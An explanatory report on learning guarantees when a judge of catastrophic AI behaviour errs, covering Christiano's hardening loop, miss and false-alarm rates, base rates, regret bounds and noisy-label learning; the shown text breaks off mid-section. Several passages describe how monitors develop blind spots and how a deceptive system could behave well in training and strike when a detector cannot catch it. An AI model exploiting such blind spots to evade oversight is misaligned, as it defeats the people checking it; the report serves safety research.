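# Learning guarantees when the judge of catastrophes makes mistakes

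## A judge that marks histories as catastrophic, and the two ways it can err

Learning with catastrophes is a formal model of machine learning in which some mistakes are so bad that a system must not make them even once. Most learning systems improve by trial and error, doing more of whatever earned a high score. This works only where mistakes are tolerable. A self-driving car, for example, must not have to hit people to learn to avoid them. Designers can instead use a judge, which is a person, program or team that labels the system's behavior catastrophic or acceptable, and train the system on those labels before it acts in the world. Mathematical guarantees for such training usually assume that the judge is right, but real judges make mistakes, and how much of a guarantee still holds depends on which mistakes they make.

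The model comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. He wrote it up in May 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong under his username (paulfchristiano, 2019). *Learning with catastrophes* uses the example of a car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

### Episodes, histories and the judge

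In this model, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. It works through a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a history, which is the full record of the agent's observations and actions. The agent also receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it did its task in that episode. (Christiano calls the history a "transcript" and the judge an "oracle".) Ordinary supervised learning, where a system labels single inputs such as photographs, is the special case in which a history contains one input and one label.

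During training, the designers may show the judge any history, including invented ones, so training can start before the agent has any contact with the real world. For a self-driving car, they can invent a scene with a street, a child and a ball, run the car's software on it, and ask the judge about the result. Once the agent acts for real, the judge is no longer available, because the car can't wait for a reviewer to approve each turn of the wheel. A single catastrophic history at that stage counts as immediate failure.

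Christiano scores a learning method separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on the total reward if none happens, so no amount of reward makes up for a catastrophe. He asks the agent to earn as much reward as the best policy, within a given class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. He also describes a batch version, in which the agent first goes through many training episodes where catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its later behaviour counts.

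The model makes one assumption about the world, which is that some policy exists whose histories the judge never calls catastrophic, whatever the environment does. If this holds and calls to the judge are unlimited, a simple procedure called the hardening loop leads a competent learner to such a policy. The loop searches for histories the judge flags, trains the agent on them, and repeats until it finds none. The model therefore doesn't need the stronger assumption that the situations the agent will meet resemble those it trained on.

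### What the judge has to decide

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the judge considers only outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate. Then for every observation the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter how the agent acts, so no policy is safe in all environments and the model has no solution. Shah saw two ways to fix this, either limiting what the environment can do or having the judge also consider the agent's actions and, in effect, whether it was knowable that they would cause something bad.

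A commenter named rmoehn replied that Christiano's post already takes the second way. The judge in that post sees both actions and observations, and should flag a history only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that one could fairly expect the agent to handle them. Shah knew this but objected that the post doesn't say such a judge must be able to decide whether the agent is accountable for what happened, and rmoehn agreed.

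The model still holds after this exchange, but the judge's job is harder. It is easy to recognise that a pedestrian has died, but harder to decide whether a car at a lawful speed could have stopped for someone who ran out from behind a van. That decision takes judgement about what information the car's software had and when, and a judge who flags every death will mark some faultless driving as catastrophic. As Shah noted, the goal also narrows from preventing all catastrophes to preventing those the agent could have foreseen.

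Christiano thinks a human may be enough to judge weak systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human reviewer, so the reviewer's approval would be little evidence that the actions are safe. For such systems, he proposes a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. He says the team also needs a solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem.

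That addition matters because competence alone does not make a judge reliable. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B that gives a reward B(y) for each action y of a weaker agent A. B wants A to do its best by B's own goals, which a function U measures. If B(y) is a good enough estimate of U(y), relative to what A can work out, then A's best way to earn reward is to serve B's goals. But the estimate can fall short even when B is smarter than A. For example, an expert programmer may overlook a flaw in a hundred thousand lines of code written by a novice who knows where the flaw is. The model comes with no general solution, so a judge that makes mistakes is the normal case to plan for.

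### Missed catastrophes and false alarms

In Christiano's model, a catastrophe is whatever the judge says it is, so the judge cannot be wrong. To call a verdict an error, we need a separate standard, such as the verdict the judge's designers would reach with all the facts and unlimited time. Someone has to choose that standard, and the choice affects which verdicts count as errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the example of a checker that accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Whether that is an error depends on whether the checker's designer cared about the reasoning.

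With a standard in place, a judge can go wrong in two ways. A missed catastrophe is a catastrophic history that the judge accepts. A false alarm is an acceptable history that the judge calls catastrophic. The miss rate m is the share of catastrophic histories that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of acceptable histories that it flags. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 histories, of which 20 are catastrophic:

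| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 18 | 2 (missed catastrophes) | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Here m = 2/20 = 0.10 and f = 49/980 = 0.05. Although f is small, 49 of the 67 flags are false alarms, because acceptable histories are much more common than catastrophic ones. Accuracy is a poor guide when catastrophes are rare. This judge is right 949 times, but a judge that accepted everything would be right 980 times and catch no catastrophes.

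A better summary is J = 1 − m − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals (1 − m) − f, the rate at which the judge flags catastrophic histories minus the rate at which it flags acceptable ones. J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for the judge in the table, 0 for the judge that accepts everything, and 1 for a perfect judge. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information. When J is negative, which can go down to −1, the judge flags acceptable histories more often than catastrophic ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls such a judge "anti-informative". J gives equal weight to the missed-catastrophe rate m and the false-alarm rate f. A designer who cannot tolerate even one catastrophe will not weigh them equally, so m and f must also be considered separately.

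Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured both error rates for language models that judged histories from a simulated customer-support desk. The set held 100 clean histories, generated by a script that always follows the desk's procedure, and 300 copies with one planted fault each, such as a refund paid without the required eligibility check. These faults are hardly catastrophes, but the experimenter knows which histories contain one, and few studies of judges have labels that certain. A model with 14 billion parameters, told to check every step, missed 14% of the faults and raised no false alarms, so its J was about 0.86. The same model, told to judge only the customer's request and the final reply, missed 39% of the faults and flagged 33% of the clean histories, for a J of 0.28. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters, told to check every step, missed only 1% of the faults but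 flagged every clean history, so its J was slightly below 0. A comparison based only on faults caught would have ranked the smaller model first, even though its verdicts carried no information about which histories had faults.

The results for the judge that read only the reply also bear on Shah's point about outcomes. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged from the clean history, so the judge could not tell the two apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged their clean counterparts just as often.

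### A clash of vocabulary

The literature uses "positive" in two opposite senses. Mohammadi follows medical testing, where a positive result means that the test found something, so a "false positive" is a clean history that the judge flags. Most of the recent experiments come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training language models in which an automatic verifier gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for each answer it rejects. There "positive" means accepted, so when Gupta and Joshi or Rad and colleagues write "false positive", they mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which corresponds to a missed catastrophe. Their "false negative" is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, which corresponds to a false alarm. J is the same under both conventions because it subtracts both error rates. This report states all results below as missed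 catastrophes and false alarms, whatever terms their sources use.

### Four kinds of error

Two judges with the same m and f can be very different to learn from, because the rates don't determine which histories the judge gets wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separated random errors from systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, and Gupta and Joshi distinguished the systematic errors that a learner can exploit from other systematic errors. An older line of learning theory studies errors chosen by an adversary.

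- A random error depends only on whether the history is catastrophic, and on nothing else about it.
- A systematic error depends on some property of the history, such as its format or a keyword, and recurs whenever the property does.
- An exploitable error is a systematic missed catastrophe whose trigger the learner can produce, so that training reinforces it.
- An adversarial error is one that an opponent picks, usually within a limit on how many verdicts the opponent may change.

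The error rates m and f stay fixed while the agent learns if errors are random, but Egashira and colleagues point out that they can change if errors are systematic, since the agent may learn to trigger or avoid them. The support-desk experiment shows how far a rate could move. The 14-billion-parameter judge that checked every step missed 43 of the 300 faults, and 41 of those were invented promises to the customer. Of the four such promises used in the experiment, the judge caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. Its 14% miss rate therefore depends on the mixture of faults tested. For an agent whose only fault was inventing promises, in the same four wordings, the miss rate would be 82%. Three of the four promises came close to being a blind spot, which is a set of catastrophic histories that the judge accepts every time.

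In some models, the error occurs somewhere other than in a judge. A corrupt reward Markov decision process, for example, has no separate judge, but the reward the agent observes may differ from the true reward in some states.

### Regret and the form of a guarantee

Theorists usually measure a learner's success by its regret. In the standard setting, regret after T rounds is the total reward of the best policy the learner is compared with, minus the learner's own total reward. A typical good result is that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like the square root of T, for instance, a learner loses about 1,000 units of reward over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. That is excellent for choosing advertisements, but if each lost unit is a crash, the learner crashes about 1,000 times while becoming a good driver.

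Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to ordinary regret guarantees because most of them assume that every mistake is recoverable and rely on algorithms that essentially try all possible behaviours. In their model, the payoff of each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. A learner with a 99.9% chance in each round has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds (0.999^1000).

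So they require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero. Their learner has no judge, but it can ask a mentor what to do, and regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. They prove that in general a learner must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But both the regret and the rate of asking can go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and the mentor's action in one situation works nearly as well in similar ones. The mentor need not be perfect, so a learner with zero regret may still cause a catastrophe, with the same probability as the mentor.

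Under the other common form of guarantee, the learned policy has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, called the confidence. Here the error is the probability that a new episode ends in catastrophe. The parameter δ accounts for the risk that the training or test episodes were unrepresentative by chance, and ε is the error allowed even when they were representative. Making either smaller requires more data.

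A simple test of a finished policy is to run it through n independent episodes and pass it if none is catastrophic. A policy whose true error is above ε passes with probability below (1 − ε)^n. Keeping that probability below δ = 0.05 for ε = 0.001 takes about 3,000 episodes. The guarantee covers only episodes drawn in the same way as the test episodes, so it is much weaker than a guarantee of safety whatever the environment does. Wei Dai, replying to Shah in the same comment thread, quoted Christiano's argument that good behaviour on average over the training situations is not enough, because powerful systems that fail may quickly cause irreversible damage.

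The calculation also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses half of all catastrophes at random, the test needs about 6,000 episodes for the same guarantee, because only half the catastrophes are flagged. With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05, a policy that never causes a catastrophe still collects about 150 flags in 3,000 episodes and fails, unless someone re-examines the flags. More work can solve both problems, but if the policy's catastrophes all lie in a blind spot, the policy passes no matter how many episodes are run.

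## Searching for catastrophes with a judge that errs

A test of a finished policy only determines whether the policy is used. In the hardening loop, the judge flags histories during training, and each flagged history changes the agent, so the judge's mistakes also change the agent.

### The loop with a perfect judge

Christiano proposes running the loop before each real episode:

1. Search over all possible environments, running the agent in each one to obtain a history.
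2. If the judge flags a history, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If the judge flags nothing, let the agent begin the real episode.

The loop ends because a good learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. In online learning, a learner predicts one case at a time and then sees the right answer. Many classes of rules have a mistake bound, the largest number of mistakes the best learner makes on any sequence of cases. Every flagged history is a mistake by the current agent, so the mistake bound limits how often the loop can return to step 1. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) gives the same argument for learning from equivalence queries. In that model, the learner proposes a complete rule, and a teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample.

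The number of rounds this takes can depend heavily on which counterexamples the teacher returns. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true rule marks exactly one of n points as positive and the learner may propose only rules of this kind. A hostile teacher can force n − 1 rounds by always returning the point the learner has just proposed, which rules out only that point. If the teacher instead picks at random between the two points where the proposal and the truth differ, it reveals the correct point half the time, so the learner needs only a few rounds on average.

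Christiano sees the search as the loop's big problem, because it takes exponential time. He replaces it with adversarial training, a game in which a second system plays the environment and tries to bring about a catastrophic history. This adversary receives +1 when the judge flags the history and −1 when the judge accepts it. If the adversary wins none of N games, the agent goes on to a real episode.

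This substitute weakens the guarantee. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies the same effect in classifiers, where an attacker alters inputs to cause errors. A learner can become robust to every permitted alteration if the attacker finds an error whenever one exists. If the attacker is imperfect, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same attacker, and only if it doesn't adapt. An imperfect judge limits the hardening loop in a similar way, even when the search is perfect.

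### The same loop with errors

Christiano's argument assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. The derivation that follows is original to this report and drops that assumption. Let K be the set of truly catastrophic histories and K′ the set that the judge flags. Suppose that the search is still perfect and, for now, that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same history.

The loop uses K′ as the definition of a catastrophe and never refers to K. If the loop ends, the agent produces no history in K′, whatever the environment does. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on where K and K′ differ.

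- **In K but not in K′:** these are missed catastrophes. The search finds them, the judge accepts them, and the agent never receives a −1 for them. The final policy may still produce them.
- **In K′ but not in K:** these are false alarms. Each one teaches the agent to avoid something acceptable, which shrinks the set of permitted policies. The best policy that remains may earn less reward.

False alarms in a single situation can leave no policy that passes. Suppose a child steps out between parked cars. The judge correctly flags driving on as a catastrophe, but it also flags braking hard, because of the car behind, and swerving into the empty oncoming lane. Every policy has to take one of these actions. The model requires a policy to be safe in all environments, including the one with this child, so no policy passes and the loop never ends. The mistake bound doesn't help, because it assumes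 that some policy in the learner's class gets every case right. The loop can also run forever when a policy that avoids K′ exists but the agent's software can't represent it, which is more likely if the false alarms follow no pattern.

Designers can notice this kind of trouble because either training doesn't finish or the agent becomes too timid to be useful. They get no such warning of missed catastrophes, because the loop ends with a search that finds no catastrophes, just as it would with a perfect judge. If a single missed history then occurs in the real world, the agent has failed by Christiano's standard.

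A further problem is that adversarial training pushes the search towards the judge's false alarms and away from its misses, because the adversary's reward also depends on K′. The adversary loses a point for every missed catastrophe it produces, so it learns to stop producing them. Once the agent has learned to avoid the catastrophes that the judge recognises, the adversary can win only by producing false alarms.

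### Fixed errors and fresh errors

So far, the judge has repeated the same errors whenever it is asked the same question. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) calls a teacher persistent if it always gives the same answer to a repeated question. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) credits Sakakibara with the alternative, in which each answer may be wrong with some probability, independently of the teacher's earlier answers to the same question. A fixed computer program is persistent, but a tired human reviewer, or a language model that picks its words partly at random, may change its verdict on a second reading. Persistent errors can be random as well as systematic, since a judge could in effect toss a coin once for each history and stick to the result.

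False alarms are much worse for the loop when errors are fresh than when they are persistent. Suppose a judge has a false-alarm rate of f = 0.001, redrawn at each call, and the loop ends only after 10,000 consecutive checks without a flag. An agent that never does anything wrong passes a given run of 10,000 checks with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. If its behaviour stayed the same throughout, it would need about 22 million checks on average to complete a clean run. It would also collect about 22,000 false alarms, each of which the loop would use as evidence against acceptable behaviour. A persistent judge with the same f would give each history the same verdict every time, so the agent could learn to avoid the acceptable histories that are wrongly flagged, and the loop could end.

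Missed catastrophes are easier to catch when the judge's errors are fresh than when they are fixed. If the judge misses at random with m = 0.2, it misses the same catastrophic history five times in a row with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.0003. If the miss is fixed, the judge misses that history every time. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) points out that a learner gains no information by repeating a question to a persistent teacher.

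The extra looks have a price, however. If designers treat a history as catastrophic when any of five looks produces a flag, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. It is cheaper to look again only at flagged histories and keep a flag if a fresh verdict confirms it. The false-alarm rate then falls to one in a million, and the blameless agent passes its 10,000 checks 99% of the time. The miss rate rises from 0.2 to 0.36, because a true flag now has to survive two verdicts, but five such examinations still let a catastrophe through only 0.6% of the time. (Voting among several different judges raises further questions, which a later section covers.)

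This repair works for flags because there are few of them. Nothing distinguishes a missed catastrophe from the other accepted histories, so finding it requires judging all of them again. If the judge always makes the same error on the same history, finding it also requires a better judge.

### When catastrophes are rare

The share of flags that are true depends on the base rate, which is the share of histories that are catastrophic. Suppose the base rate is one in a million, and the judge has m = 0.1 and f = 0.001. In a million histories, the judge raises on average 0.9 true flags and 1,000 false alarms, or about 1,100 false alarms for each true flag. Even if it caught every catastrophe, it would raise 1,000 false alarms for each true flag. Reducing f by a factor of ten would reduce the number of false alarms by the same factor.

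In general, the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a history is catastrophic, multiplied by (1 − m)/f. In this example the multiplier is 900, which is high for a judge but far too small to offset odds of one in a million.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection, two-thirds of the alarms are real if f is 0.00001, but only about 2% are real if f is 0.001. Reducing detection to 70% matters much less, lowering the share of real alarms at the smaller f only to 58%. Axelsson also reviewed research on operators of power stations and other plants, and concluded that most would lose faith in a device long before the share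 of real alarms fell to 2%.

Language models that act as judges have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, reports that when 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer of the bad citations, but 9.3% of its flags were correct because it raised far fewer false alarms.

This effect is hard to see in most tests of judges because so many of the test histories are bad. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless one. On such a set, a judge with m = f = 0.1 is right in 90% of its flags. At one catastrophe per million histories, the same judge is right about once in 111,000 flags. Lowering f may also raise m, since Yang and colleagues found that fewer false alarms went with more misses across most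 of the models.

Designers who mainly want to measure how often something bad happens may accept that trade. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates how many views go to content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1% of views do, an f of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. The team therefore tunes the labelling model for few false alarms, within a limit on misses. When the measured rate jumps, it runs the labels again and sends the most influential flags to experts. (With known error rates it is also possible to correct the estimate itself, a technique that belongs with random verdict errors in the next section.)

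A system that must never cause a catastrophe needs a different balance between false alarms and missed catastrophes. When catastrophes are rare, most of the judge's errors are false alarms, which people can clear with enough work. Missing a catastrophe matters more, even if it is the only one in a million histories.

### Searching where catastrophes are likely

One way to get more true flags without improving the judge is to show the judge histories that are more likely to be catastrophic. In *Online Learning 2* (2016), Ryan Carey wrote up Jessica Taylor's idea for doing this. It uses a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of k policies and sees the result only of the one it picked. During an exploration phase, the learner may pick catastrophic policies, because the episodes are simulated or only go to human overseers. It then chooses one policy for real use.

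A policy's payoff on a situation is R − C/τ, where R is the reward (at most b), C is the risk of catastrophe and τ is a very small number called the risk tolerance. With τ = 0.000001, a certain catastrophe costs a million units. If the learner samples situations as they occur in real use, a standard algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to

k (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

to find, with probability 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best. The term 1/τ makes this hopeless for small τ.

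Carey instead lets the learner sample from a guess about where each policy is dangerous. The true risk distribution gives the probability of each situation given that the policy caused a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know this distribution, but its guess must contain a "grain of truth", which means that it gives every situation at least 1/a of its true probability, for some known constant a. The learner scales each penalty down to correct for having looked in dangerous places on purpose, and caps it at a(b + ε). The number of samples is then proportional to

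k (b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ) / ε².

With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = 0.000001 and a = 100, this is about 80 million times smaller. The squares exaggerate the gain. A reply under *Online Learning 2* says that the quadratic dependence on a is almost certainly unnecessary, and that the main idea is to replace the dependence on 1/τ with a dependence on a.

The cap does no harm if the judge is right. Carey assumes that at least one policy carries no risk, so the best payoff is at least zero. A policy within ε of the best therefore has an average penalty below b + ε. If the guess contains a grain of truth, no scaled penalty for that policy can exceed a(b + ε), so the cap never applies to it.

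Carey's proof assumes that the learner observes the true risk, but the same method also helps with a judge that errs. Suppose that each situation either causes a catastrophe under a given policy or doesn't. If the policy has any catastrophic situations, a guess with a = 100 draws one at least 1% of the time. With m = 0.1 and f = 0.001, a million samples then give at least 9,000 true flags and about 990 false alarms, or nine true flags for each false alarm, instead of 1,100 false alarms for each true flag. The cap also reduces the average penalty from false alarms, which at a rate of 0.001 would otherwise lower every policy's score by 1,000 units, against a reward of at most 1. The capped penalty is at most 0.001 × 110 = 0.11, slightly above the tolerance ε = 0.1, so Carey's proof no longer holds exactly.

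None of this helps with a blind spot, because the learner may sample it thousands of times and record a penalty of zero each time. Carey concedes that it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every situation, and designers who build their guess from earlier flags will give least weight to the catastrophes that the judge misses. Dobi and colleagues use a related method at Pinterest, where content with a high risk score is more likely to enter the sample. They add a small constant to every score so that even the most harmless-looking content could still be selected.

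### Small risks over many episodes

Suppose the search has done well, and the final policy causes a catastrophe with probability 0.00001 per episode. The chance that it gets through a million episodes without one is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.00005, so it will almost surely cause at least one. To keep the chance of a catastrophe over a million episodes to about 1%, the risk per episode would have to be about 0.00000001. Showing this with 95% confidence by direct testing would take about 300 million episodes without a catastrophe, with a perfect judge. A judge with f = 0.001 would raise about 300,000 false alarms over that many episodes.

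Developers usually test a model on far fewer requests than it will receive in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that behaves safely in a small trial but reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They measured how likely each test request was to produce an unwanted behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests. This let them forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. The forecasts don't account for unwanted behaviour that the judge fails to recognise.

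The same arithmetic explains why Plaut and colleagues ask for more than an average error that shrinks to zero. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Its average risk per round is 0.00001, and this average keeps falling if the number of mistakes grows like the square root of the number of rounds. But its chance of getting through the million rounds without a catastrophe is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. Plaut and colleagues use the product of payoffs as their objective, which gives this chance even if the risks in different rounds are related, because of the chain rule of probability.

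Their learner keeps the product high by limiting both the number of mistakes and how much each one lowers the product. A standard online learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare. Before taking an action, the learner also compares the situation with earlier ones in which its mentor took that action, and asks the mentor for help if none is close enough. A mistake in a familiar situation lowers the product only a little, since they assume that the mentor's actions carry over to similar situations.

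The guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. If n numbers describe each situation, then over T rounds the regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions to the mentor grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With n = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 0.5 and the learner asks about 700,000 questions. Since regret only compares the learner with its mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no nearly safe mentor.

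Carey's follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, allows regret to grow with time but penalizes catastrophes extremely heavily. An adversary chooses the situations, and at each step the learner either explores, which is safe but earns nothing, or acts for real. Both the regret and the number of exploration steps grow like T^(5/6) and do not depend on τ. With the post's example value of τ = 10^−20, the penalty is so large that a learner meeting this bound over a million steps would have a total risk on the order of 10^−14.

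The learner can achieve that only if it has estimates of how often to check each choice, and these may err toward too many checks but never too few. In this example, even a risk of about 10^−19 requires a check every time. The verdicts of a judge with f = 0.001 can't supply such estimates, and Carey accepts that the estimates would be very difficult to obtain.

### What a catastrophe detector has to do

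Since testing can't reach such small risks, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate them without having to find an example. Its proposal, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, relies on a catastrophe detector C that checks the actions of an AI system M. The detector doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to meet two requirements:

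- Whatever catastrophe M might cause, C must have a fair chance of noticing it.
- There must be some version of M that does useful work and hardly ever sets C off.

The first requirement limits missed catastrophes, and a low average miss rate isn't enough to meet it. A detector that catches 99% of catastrophes fails if the other 1% are all of a kind that it never catches. The second requirement limits false alarms, but C may still flag many harmless actions as long as some useful system can do without them. In the hardening loop, K′ may be larger than K if it doesn't rule out every good policy.

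The Center mainly worries about a deceptive system that behaves well in training and waits for a chance to do harm. Such a system will occasionally misjudge whether it is in training and act too soon. Even if the detector would only rarely recognise the harmful action, the deceptive system is still slightly more likely to trigger it than a benign one, and a good enough estimate would show the difference. The Center thinks that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catching a skilled burglar might be enough. A detector with no chance at all is useless, because a deceptive system that knows this can cause the catastrophe while appearing benign.

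This distinction makes little difference to an ordinary test, because a detection rate of one in a trillion looks the same as zero in any feasible number of episodes. It matters only if someone can estimate the tiny probability by analysing the system itself. False alarms limit this method too, because the estimate can't distinguish benign systems from deceptive ones if the benign ones trigger the detector by accident more often than the deceptive ones give themselves away.

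The Center doesn't yet know how to build a detector that meets both requirements. Its starting point is a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time than M, can question M and run experiments, and flags whatever it doesn't understand. Flagging so broadly should reduce misses, but it makes the second requirement harder to meet, because a stronger system will often do useful things that a weaker one doesn't understand.

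Estimation is also at an early stage. One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the behaviour and corrects for how unusual they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that this is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, and tries instead to extrapolate from the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. Nine steps of probability 0.1, for example, give a probability of one in a billion. The method often beat the best earlier one when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as a safety audit might, the earlier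 method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

These experiments used small language models with one to four layers. The rare event was the model producing a particular word or word fragment, which a computer can check without error. If a fallible judge replaced that check, even an exact method would give the probability of K′, not of K.

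## Verdicts flipped at random

The hardening loop treats each verdict as a fact about one history. A designer can instead fit a single rule to verdicts on many histories, treating each verdict as evidence of where the boundary between catastrophic and acceptable histories lies. If the judge's errors are random, no simple boundary fits them, and enough correct verdicts outweigh them. This works even if the errors are persistent, because the learner compares verdicts on different histories and doesn't need to ask about the same history twice.

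### The rule with the fewest disagreements

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of such errors, now called random classification noise. Histories come from some fixed distribution, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on each one independently with probability η. The rate is the same for catastrophic and acceptable histories, so m = f = η and J = 1 − 2η. The model requires η to be below 1/2, since at 1/2 the verdicts carry no information about which histories are catastrophic.

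With a perfect judge, the learner can pick any rule that agrees with every verdict. With a noisy one, a single wrong verdict can rule out the correct rule, and perhaps every other rule too. Angluin and Laird therefore pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest verdicts. Suppose a rule differs from the correct one on a share d of histories. It disagrees with a verdict when the rule is wrong and the judge is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or when the rule is right and the judge is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Together these make

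η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the verdicts. A rule with an error of ε or more disagrees more often than that, by at least ε(1 − 2η). Once the sample is large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half of this gap, no bad rule can come out ahead. For N candidate rules and a failure probability of δ, the proof needs

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

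verdicts. A designer who knows only an upper bound on η can use the bound in its place.

For a million candidate rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 550,000 verdicts when η = 0.1 and about 8.8 million when η = 0.4. The sixteenfold difference comes from the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², which rises from about 1.6 to 25.

A perfect judge would need only about 1,700 verdicts, because the formula for that case does not square ε. Most of the increase from 1,700 to 550,000 therefore comes from squaring ε, not from the noise, and a better proof avoids the squaring. *Noise in Classification* (2020) explains why this is possible. A rule that is nearly correct disagrees with the correct rule on only a few histories, and on all the others the judge's errors count equally against both. The difference between their scores therefore fluctuates much less than either score does.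 *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves a bound that grows like 1/ε, but it still contains the square of the distance between η and 1/2. Noise therefore increases the number of verdicts needed, but only modestly unless the judge is close to guessing.

But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take far too long. Angluin and Laird prove that the search is NP-complete even for simple rules that require every feature in a chosen set to be present. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) shows how to avoid this search when a learner can work from estimates of probabilities alone, such as how often a feature occurs in catastrophic histories, without using individual examples. Any class of rules that such a learner can handle efficiently remains efficiently learnable with noise at any rate below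 1/2. This covered nearly every class then known to be learnable. The exception was parity, where the answer depends on whether a set of features contains an odd or even number of ones.

### Unequal rates and the corrected loss

Few judges miss catastrophes exactly as often as they raise false alarms. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows different error rates for the two classes, a model called class-conditional noise. It assumes that the learner knows both rates and that J is positive.

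A learner normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly its rule did on a history. The loss depends on the truth, which the learner can't see. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with a corrected loss that depends on the verdict and has the right average. Let ℓ_C be the rule's loss on a history if it is catastrophic and ℓ_A its loss if it is acceptable. Let x be the corrected loss when the judge flags the history and y the corrected loss when the judge accepts it. The averages come out right if

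(1 − m)x + my = ℓ_C

fx + (1 − f)y = ℓ_A.

The first line covers a catastrophic history, which the judge flags with probability 1 − m, and the second an acceptable one. Solving the two equations gives

x = ((1 − f)ℓ_C − mℓ_A) / J

y = ((1 − m)ℓ_A − fℓ_C) / J.

Suppose m = 0.2 and f = 0.01, so J = 0.79, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Average if catastrophic | Average if acceptable |
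|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts the history | 1.253 | −0.013 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule flags the history | −0.253 | 1.013 | 0 | 1 |

If the rule accepts a catastrophic history, for example, its corrected loss is 1.253 in 80% of cases and −0.013 in the other 20%, for an average of 1. The values above 1 make up for the catastrophes that the judge misses, and the negative values cancel the false alarms.

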